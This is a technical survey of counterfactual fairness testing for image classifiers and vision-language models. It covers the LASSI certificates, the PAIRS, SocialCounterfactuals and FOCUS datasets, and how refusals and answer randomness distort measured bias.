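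Classifier A, tested on 10,000 patients, fails with an average difference of only half a percentage point. Classifier B has an average difference of three percentage points but passes because it was tested on only 100 patients.

Large samples are easy to get for this kind of test. CIT-LR compares a classifier's outputs with one another and needs no diagnoses, so a tester could run it on most of CheXpert's 224,316 X-rays. Audits of group fairness often need a correct diagnosis for every image, and labelling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, according to Gao and Gronsbell's *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2026). Their method estimates the missing diagnoses from a small labelled set. This cuts the variance of the fairness estimate by about half, roughly as much as doubling the labelled sample would.

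But testing more patients reduces only the random error. If the generator raises the disease probability by half a point whenever it changes the label, a fair classifier will look like classifier A and fail any large enough test.

Setting a tolerance in advance can keep a test from failing a classifier over a tiny effect. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) distinguishes exact equality from equality within a margin that the user chooses. The paper studies group fairness, but a counterfactual test can use the same distinction. If the whole 95% interval must lie within a margin of one point, classifier A passes with 10,000 patients and neither classifier passes with 100. The size of the margin is a medical and moral decision, but the margin should at least exceed the difference found in the reconstruction control.

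### How LASSI certifies a photograph

A statistical test samples a few edits of each picture. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, wanted a guarantee over infinitely many. Their method, LASSI, uses the latent codes of a normalizing flow called Glow. To define similar people, it takes the average code of pictures with an attribute, such as pale skin, and subtracts the average code of pictures without it. The result is a direction a. If E(x) is the code of photograph x, the people who count as similar are those whose codes lie on the line segment

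$$S(x) = \{E(x) + t\,a : |t| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

In most of the CelebA experiments ε is 1, so the segment runs in both directions by the full difference between the two averages.

LASSI trains a network R to send all the codes on a segment to nearly the same point, and a classifier C to predict the label from that point. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. Vary t at random, run R on each code, and find the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the results. A theorem gives a distance d₁ such that the centre for any other photograph on the segment lies within d₁ of this one.
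2. Add random noise to the centre 100,000 times and let C label each noisy copy. The most common label wins. The more decisively it wins, the greater the distance d₂ within which it is sure to remain the winner.
3. If d₁ is less than d₂, certify the photograph.

The distance in the second step is

$$d_2 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where σ is the amount of noise, p<sub>A</sub> a lower bound on the winner's probability, p<sub>B</sub> an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 2.5, as on CelebA, bounds of 99% and 1% give a distance of 5.8, and bounds of 90% and 10% give 3.2. If d₁ is 4, LASSI certifies the photograph in the first case only.

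The first step fails with a probability of at most 1% and the second with a probability of at most 0.1%, so each certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9%. This probability accounts for chance errors in the random sampling and does not measure the share of people whom the classifier treats equally.

The guarantee covers the classifier that decides by vote. *Position* (2025), a critique of security claims based on certificates, describes smoothing as turning the model into a new "smoothed classifier" and certifying that classifier. An auditor therefore cannot use smoothing to certify an ordinary network that a company runs without the vote.

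### How many photographs LASSI certified

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 CelebA photographs, with smiling as the label. They compared it with a network trained on the same Glow codes without the fairness penalty. They also counted how often both ends of the segment got the same label as the original photograph.

| Sensitive attribute | Ordinary: certified | Ordinary: same label at both ends | LASSI: certified | LASSI: same label at both ends |
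|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 78.4% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 75.8% | 91.3% | 97.9% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0% | 77.9% | 86.5% | 96.9% |

Apart from sampling errors, the share of photographs whose label never changes lies between the two figures for each network. For the ordinary network and pale skin, this share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 78.4%. A certificate may therefore be missing only because the bounds are too loose, so its absence is not evidence of discrimination.

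LASSI's accuracy was 85.5% to 86.4% in the smiling experiments, about the same as the ordinary network's. An 18-layer convolutional network that saw the photographs directly reached 90.9%, so working from Glow's codes lowered accuracy. Larger pictures were also harder to certify. The share certified for pale skin fell from 98.0% at 64 by 64 pixels to 70.6% at 128 by 128. On FairFace, where the attribute was being Black and the segment was half as long, LASSI certified 95.0% of photographs when the task was to tell people under 30 from older ones, but 65.9% when the task was to choose among nine age groups.

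Peychev and colleagues left out CelebA's "Male" label to avoid harmful stereotypes. They also point out that an attribute with only a few values needs no smoothing, because the tester can check each value in turn. When sex is coded with two values, this check is the ordinary flip test.

### Later certificates

LASSI's certificates are local, so each new photograph needs its own certificate, which takes up to six seconds to compute. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* argues that local checks cannot certify individual fairness, which has to hold for every possible input. Its method encodes the whole network as an optimisation problem, and a solver either proves that no violation exists or returns one. Peychev and colleagues had ruled out solvers for their own task because solvers do not scale to Glow and large networks.

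*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and randomises the sensitive feature during training in a way that provably adds no bias, which avoids checking the finished network. This requires data that contain a sensitive feature to randomise, and a photograph does not contain one.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing from classifiers to generative models. It concerns robustness, not fairness, and identifies the amount of computation as a main obstacle, since a certificate typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. A generative model has to write a whole answer for each copy.

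### When the generator misses a relevant change

A LASSI certificate applies only to pictures on the line segment. If Glow lightens a face but leaves the hair and freckles unchanged, the certificate doesn't cover a version in which those change too, even if a human would call it the same person with paler skin. The segment can also include correlated changes, such as added makeup, as other edits can. Peychev and colleagues say that formal guarantees about the generator are hard to obtain, and that certificates may not always transfer to the real world.

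The share of photographs certified varies widely with the choice of direction. For pale skin, the ordinary network was certified on 0.6% of photographs when the direction came from subtracting average codes, 34.0% with Denton and colleagues' perpendicular direction, and 89.0% with a third method. The distances moved also differed, so the three results apply different definitions of similarity to the same kind of network.

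Peychev and colleagues checked LASSI's certificates on computer-drawn shapes, for which they had real pictures of the same object at 15 orientations. The classifier had to name the object's colour whatever its orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test pictures. The classifier's label changed across the real orientations for only one of the 300 (0.3%), and LASSI had not certified that picture. The test therefore included only one picture for which a certificate would have been wrong.

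Jung and colleagues' human-checked pairs, made with a different generator, are a harder test. LASSI barely changed the flip rate on these pairs, perhaps because their edits of sex fall outside the segments it trains on.

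## Audits of released vision-language models

Certificates and statistical tests apply to classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model answers questions about a picture in free text. Its answer is sometimes a refusal, and it can change when the tester rewords or repeats the question. A tester using counterfactual pairs therefore first has to decide which differences between answers count as a flip.

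### Changed answers when nothing has changed

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models an image of a person in hospital scrubs and asked whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. The image does not show which, so there is no correct label. They count a model as unbiased if it declines to choose or chooses at random. A model may also follow a cue such as an expensive suit, provided that the distribution of its answers is the same across race and sex.

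The distribution matters because most models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers "doctor" in a share p of runs on the original picture and in a share q on the edited one. If the tester runs each picture once, the answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When p and q are both 0.8, that is 32%, although the edit has no effect at all. As with FairNVT's random noise, the control is to run each picture twice. Subtracting the average repeat rate, the share of such reruns that differ, gives

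$$\text{flip rate} - \text{average repeat rate} = (p-q)^2.$$

If q falls to 0.6, the flip rate is 44% and the average repeat rate is 40%, so a 20-point effect of the edit adds only four points to the flip rate. Running each picture many times and comparing p with q directly is far more sensitive.

Auditors often omit the repeat control, which measures how many answers change when a model is given the same input again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of text-only triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five proprietary models, and notes that researchers rarely compare such figures with this baseline.

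Comparing models only by the gap between groups can also favor a model that makes more unsupported judgments. In September 2026, *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 real faces, with many questions that cannot be answered from a face. Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) assigned a role or status anyway in 99.0% of those cases, but its rates for different groups differed by only 0.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 did so in 6.9% of cases, with a gap of 4.4 points.

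### Wholly synthetic people

Fraser and Kiritchenko generated the 200 pictures in their test set, PAIRS, with Midjourney in 2023. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same setting. They used PAIRS to test four models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4.

All four models chose the male-dominated job more often for men in 20 scenarios with ambiguous jobs. In 20 everyday scenarios, three of the four rated white people as higher in status, and the difference was significant for two. Fraser and Kiritchenko also tested ten scenarios that could be read as criminal or innocent, such as a person opening a window. They asked the models to choose between pairs of labels such as "burglar" and "home-owner", and found no significant difference by race.

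They then asked the models for descriptions and stories about the same ten scenarios, and found differences in three. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime for the Black man, and none did for the white woman. mPLUG-Owl described guns that were not in the picture when a Black person held a baseball bat or wore a ski mask. However, miniGPT-4 treated only the white man in the ski mask as suspicious. A model can therefore pass a closed question about a picture and still fail an open one about the same picture.

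PAIRS has only one picture per group in each scenario, which is too few to reveal rare outputs. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) built a much larger dataset of 171,000 image-text pairs in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They generated the pictures using Stable Diffusion with cross-attention control, which keeps the layout similar when the description changes, and made extra pictures so that they could filter out poor ones. The pictures in each set show the same occupation but differ in two attributes, such as race and gender or body type and gender.

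Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used these pictures to collect more than 57 million responses. They tested five open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, and a smaller sample of answers from GPT-4o. Software scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the main measure for each set was

$$\text{MaxToxicity} = \text{highest score in the set} - \text{lowest score in the set}.$$

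The table gives results for a prompt that asked for five keywords describing the person in each picture. The pictures varied in gender and in either body type or age.

| Model | Mean MaxToxicity | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA-7b | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma-2b | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.18 |

These figures would be above zero even for an unbiased model, because the range of several random scores is positive and grows with the number of scores. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected range is 0.33 with two responses and 0.82 with ten. Real toxicity scores cluster near zero, so the effect is smaller, but Howard and colleagues do not subtract it from the range they compute for each random run.

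Which group scores highest is better evidence, because chance would favour no group. Among the most toxic responses on these pictures, 60% to 80% were about obese people. On the pictures varying in race and gender, 40% to 50% were about Black people. When Howard and colleagues asked for numerical ratings of job performance instead, most groups received similar scores, and obese people were again the main exception.

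Small additions to the prompt also changed the results. Adding one of five ethical instructions lowered the 90th percentile by 0.16 to 0.21 in three models but raised it by 0.08 in LLaVA-Gemma. An audit with one fixed prompt therefore measures the combined effect of the model and that prompt.

### Refusals

Fraser and Kiritchenko scored the male-dominated job as 1, the female-dominated job as −1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose a model chooses the male-dominated job for 80% of men and 40% of women. The average scores are 0.6 for men and −0.2 for women, a gap of 0.8. If the same model refuses 81% of the questions at random, the gap shrinks to about 0.15, although the remaining answers are as biased as before.

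Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% of a sample of PAIRS prompts and GPT-5 refused 52%. Most of the 2023 models had refused less than 20%.

Refusals can also differ by group. GPT-4o declined to give keywords for 4% to 6% of pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. These refusals may have prevented some insults and so lowered its MaxToxicity, but they also made the model less useful for these pictures. Testers should report refusals for each group as a separate outcome.

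Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by not asking about the face. They attach a photograph, presented as a picture of the user, and request something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused. The characters' jobs still depended on the user's apparent sex, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender difference in the stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B. The photographs show different people, matched by group on race and age, rather than counterfactual pairs, although the method would work well with such pairs.

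### Real photographs with edited faces

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a dataset called FOCUS and a set of tasks called REFLECT. FOCUS starts from 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. Google's image editor Gemini 3 Pro Image turned each photograph into ten versions, one for every combination of five races and two genders, making 480 pictures in all. The editing instruction allowed changes to the face, and to the hair only where the face would otherwise look implausible.

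| Test set | Pictures | Scenes | How the people were produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRS | 200 | 50 generated scenarios | Midjourney, with a manual check |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 171,000 | Generated scenes of many occupations | Stable Diffusion, with filtering |
| FOCUS | 480 | 48 real photographs | Faces edited by Gemini 3 Pro Image, with automated checks |

GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a subset of the FOCUS pictures. The average difference between pictures was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. These checks show that the edits were effective and mostly local, but they do not rule out other changes to the face, and another automated check found a different expression in 12.1% of the versions.

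Keeping the scene fixed makes it easier to attribute differences in a model's answers to gender or race. Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary answers varied more by gender and race on VisBias, a benchmark of unedited photographs, than on FOCUS. Clothes and backgrounds may explain part of that gap, although the two collections also contain different photographs.

This control can make images less realistic, since a face edited to look male may sit on a body that still looks female. The gender gap in salary answers was 0.148 where the new face did not match the body and 0.112 where it did, so the mismatch may enlarge the gap but does not explain all of it. Synthetic sets avoid the mismatch by generating the whole person, but then the whole image depends on the generator. Howard and colleagues found similar patterns on 4,934 real photographs, with the most toxic text again about Black people, but those photographs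 contained no counterfactual pairs.

### Forced choice between two faces

REFLECT's forced-choice task shows the model two versions of one photograph and asks which person seems to earn more, which seems better educated, or which it would be more comfortable approaching for directions. Each photograph has ten versions, which make 45 pairs, for a total of 2,160 comparisons per question. Chen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept the result only if the model chose the same face both times.

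Let w<sub>ij</sub> be the share of comparisons in which group i beats group j. Polarization is the average distance from an even split over the 45 pairs of groups:

$$\text{polarization} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\left|w_{ij} - 0.5\right|.$$

The maximum is 0.5, reached when one group in every pair always wins. Each w<sub>ij</sub> is estimated from at most 48 comparisons, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.06. Brackets show 95% intervals.

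| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.434 (0.415 to 0.451) | 0.423 (0.410 to 0.436) | 0.176 (0.141 to 0.214) |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 (0.400 to 0.437) | 0.393 (0.374 to 0.413) | 0.221 (0.189 to 0.254) |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 0.391 (0.372 to 0.410) | 0.180 (0.140 to 0.221) | 0.260 (0.224 to 0.295) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.380 (0.360 to 0.400) | 0.246 (0.213 to 0.280) | 0.290 (0.253 to 0.325) |

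On the income question, Gemini chose the favoured group about 93% of the time in an average pair of groups. White men often won, and Black women lost to almost every other group. The models favoured men's faces on income but women's faces on safety, so a single score for gender bias would average these two effects and could hide both.

The prompt's wording limits what these results show, because it told each model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if the judgement was a stereotype. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows this instruction will score high, whether or not it would apply them when screening candidates. Chen and colleagues varied how the prompt described the relation between the two pictures, which changed at most 2.7% of the choices, but they kept the request for stereotypes.

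They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, 87.3% of them because the model refused and the rest because its choice changed with the order. The discard rate was 9.4% for education, 13.4% for income and 35.0% for safety. The totals match the number of comparisons for one model, so these rates may not hold for all four. If, for example, women's faces won 60% of the retained safety comparisons, that would be 39% of all safety comparisons, and their share with the discarded 35% included could be anywhere from 39% to 74%.

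### One face at a time

A forced choice can make a model's slight preference look absolute. Suppose a model estimates that one person earns $66,000 and another earns $65,000, based on their faces. If the tester shows the faces separately and asks for an income bracket, both fall between $60,000 and $80,000, so the answer never changes. If the tester shows them together and asks who earns more, the model can pick the same face every time.

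REFLECT's multiple-choice task shows one picture and asks for a salary bracket or a level of education. Its differences are less certain than those from the forced choices. Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to get 95% intervals for each combination of model and question:

| Task | Gender effects whose interval excludes zero | Race effects whose interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
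| Multiple choice | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

All four models estimated higher salaries for men, most clearly GPT-5, and the estimates were usually higher for white faces. When Chen and colleagues repeated the salary question five times with random sampling, the race gap was −0.13, with an interval from −0.20 to −0.06, while the gender gap was not consistently distinguishable from zero. They also report differences in the whole distribution of answers for all eight combinations, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence they used cannot be negative, so an interval above zero is weak evidence of a difference.

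The question format can reverse the direction of a gender difference. GPT-5 tended to favour men in forced choices about education, but it assigned women a higher level of education in multiple-choice questions about the same pictures. DeepSeek-VL2, the fifth model, chose the same option so often that its multiple-choice results were uninformative.

Two of the robustness checks can serve as the missing control for flips. Mirroring the photographs changed 18% of individual salary answers and 9% of education answers. Asking for a short reason along with the answer changed 14% of salary answers and 18% of education answers. The group averages hardly changed, but because individual answers flipped this often without an edit of race, a flip rate of 15% after such an edit would not be evidence of discrimination on this task.

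The last task is closest to a real decision. The model acts as a hiring manager, reads a short biography with the portrait, and recommends a salary. Pairing 50 biographies for each occupation with 80 portraits gives 24,000 requests per model.

| Model | Race: pooled p-value | Occupations with p below 0.05 | Gender: pooled p-value | Occupations with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | below 0.001 | 6 of 6 | 0.133 | 1 of 6 |
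| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 1 of 6 | 0.349 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.470 | 3 of 6 | 0.082 | 2 of 6 |

Llama's response to race is clear. GPT-5's single significant result could easily be chance, since six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the pooled figures, which may explain Gemini's results for race. Chen and colleagues treat each combination of photograph and biography as a separate unit, but each occupation uses only eight photographs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these p-values imply.

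GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed near-total preferences when prompted to imitate stereotypes about income, but much weaker and less consistent ones when given a biography. An employer deciding whether to use either model should give more weight to the salary task.

### Eight photographs and a commercial editor

Leaving out one photograph at a time rarely changed the direction of an effect, but eight photographs cannot represent all doctors or all cooks. Chen and colleagues added two occupations, software developer and construction labourer, with four photographs each. The effects again varied by model and occupation, so even the direction found for lawyers may not hold for accountants.

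The choice of editor is harder to check. Google made both the editor and one of the tested models, and the two may have learned the same associations. If the editor made some faces look more tired or less well groomed, a model with similar training might associate those signs with low income. Chen and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice task with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image on 12 of the photographs. For each combination of three models and two questions, they counted the occupations in which both editors' images produced a gap in the same direction. On average, the directions matched in 69% of occupations for gender and 75% for race, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers interpret the results as initial evidence that the patterns do not come from one editor. The comparison is noisy because it used two photographs per occupation. It did not cover forced choice or salary recommendations,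 and it cannot reveal a bias that both editors share.

Other studies give reasons to expect such biases. In October 2026, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-image-1-mini to make 1,002 generated faces look gay or straight, without flags, symbols or extra people (*Physiognomy Revisited*). Classifiers could tell the two sets of edits apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, even though sexual orientation has no visible definition. Both models had consistently refused to judge from a single photograph whether a person was gay. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 add cosmetic styling that alters measured skin tone, particularly in women.

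Image editors also refuse some requests, which changes the test set before the audit begins. GPT-image-1-mini refused 17% to 30% of Datta and colleagues' requests, depending on the source of the faces, and refused more often when the request mentioned "gay", "Asian" or "Hispanic". In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which generates pictures from text, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race. If a tester keeps only the pairs that the editor produces, the groups may no longer contain comparable pictures.

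### Later audits in 2026

In November 2026, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues inserted people of seven races into 329 real scenes and asked models where each photograph was taken (*GeoBiaset*, 2026). The correct answer is the same whoever is inserted. Inserting a person lowered the share of guesses within 2,500 kilometres of the true location from 79.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 58.0% to 43.2% for InternVL3.5-8B.

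The person in an edited picture also hides part of the scene, so Niccoli and colleagues covered the same area in the original and edited pictures. For GeoCLIP, a specialised location model, they attribute 8.5 points of a 26.6-point drop to the hidden scenery, 0.7 to changes in the background, 8.4 to the face and 9.0 to clothes and other features of the person. Blurring the faces recovered 7.9 to 11.7 points for six of the groups but only 1.7 for white people, which suggests that white faces influence GeoCLIP's location predictions less than other faces do.

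They also report that 16% to 35% of guesses moved into the region associated with the inserted person's race, depending on the model. These figures include wrong guesses that would have landed there anyway. Comparing them with the rate at which inserting people of other races moves guesses into the same region would isolate the effect of race.

Counterfactual audits also cover images without people. *Same Chart, Different Story* (2026) tested 12 models on charts and found, across more than 155,000 responses, that the models' explanations changed with the sensitive attribute.

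*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested the newest versions in these audits, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in July 2026. Vohra asked the models to interpret medical images but attached none, giving only a description of the patient. The models still named diseases, and the diagnosis changed with the description. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a skin mole on a 65-year-old white man. If a tester's question mentions the patient's race or sex, a changed diagnosis may therefore come from the words alone. Running the same question without the image would show how often this happens.
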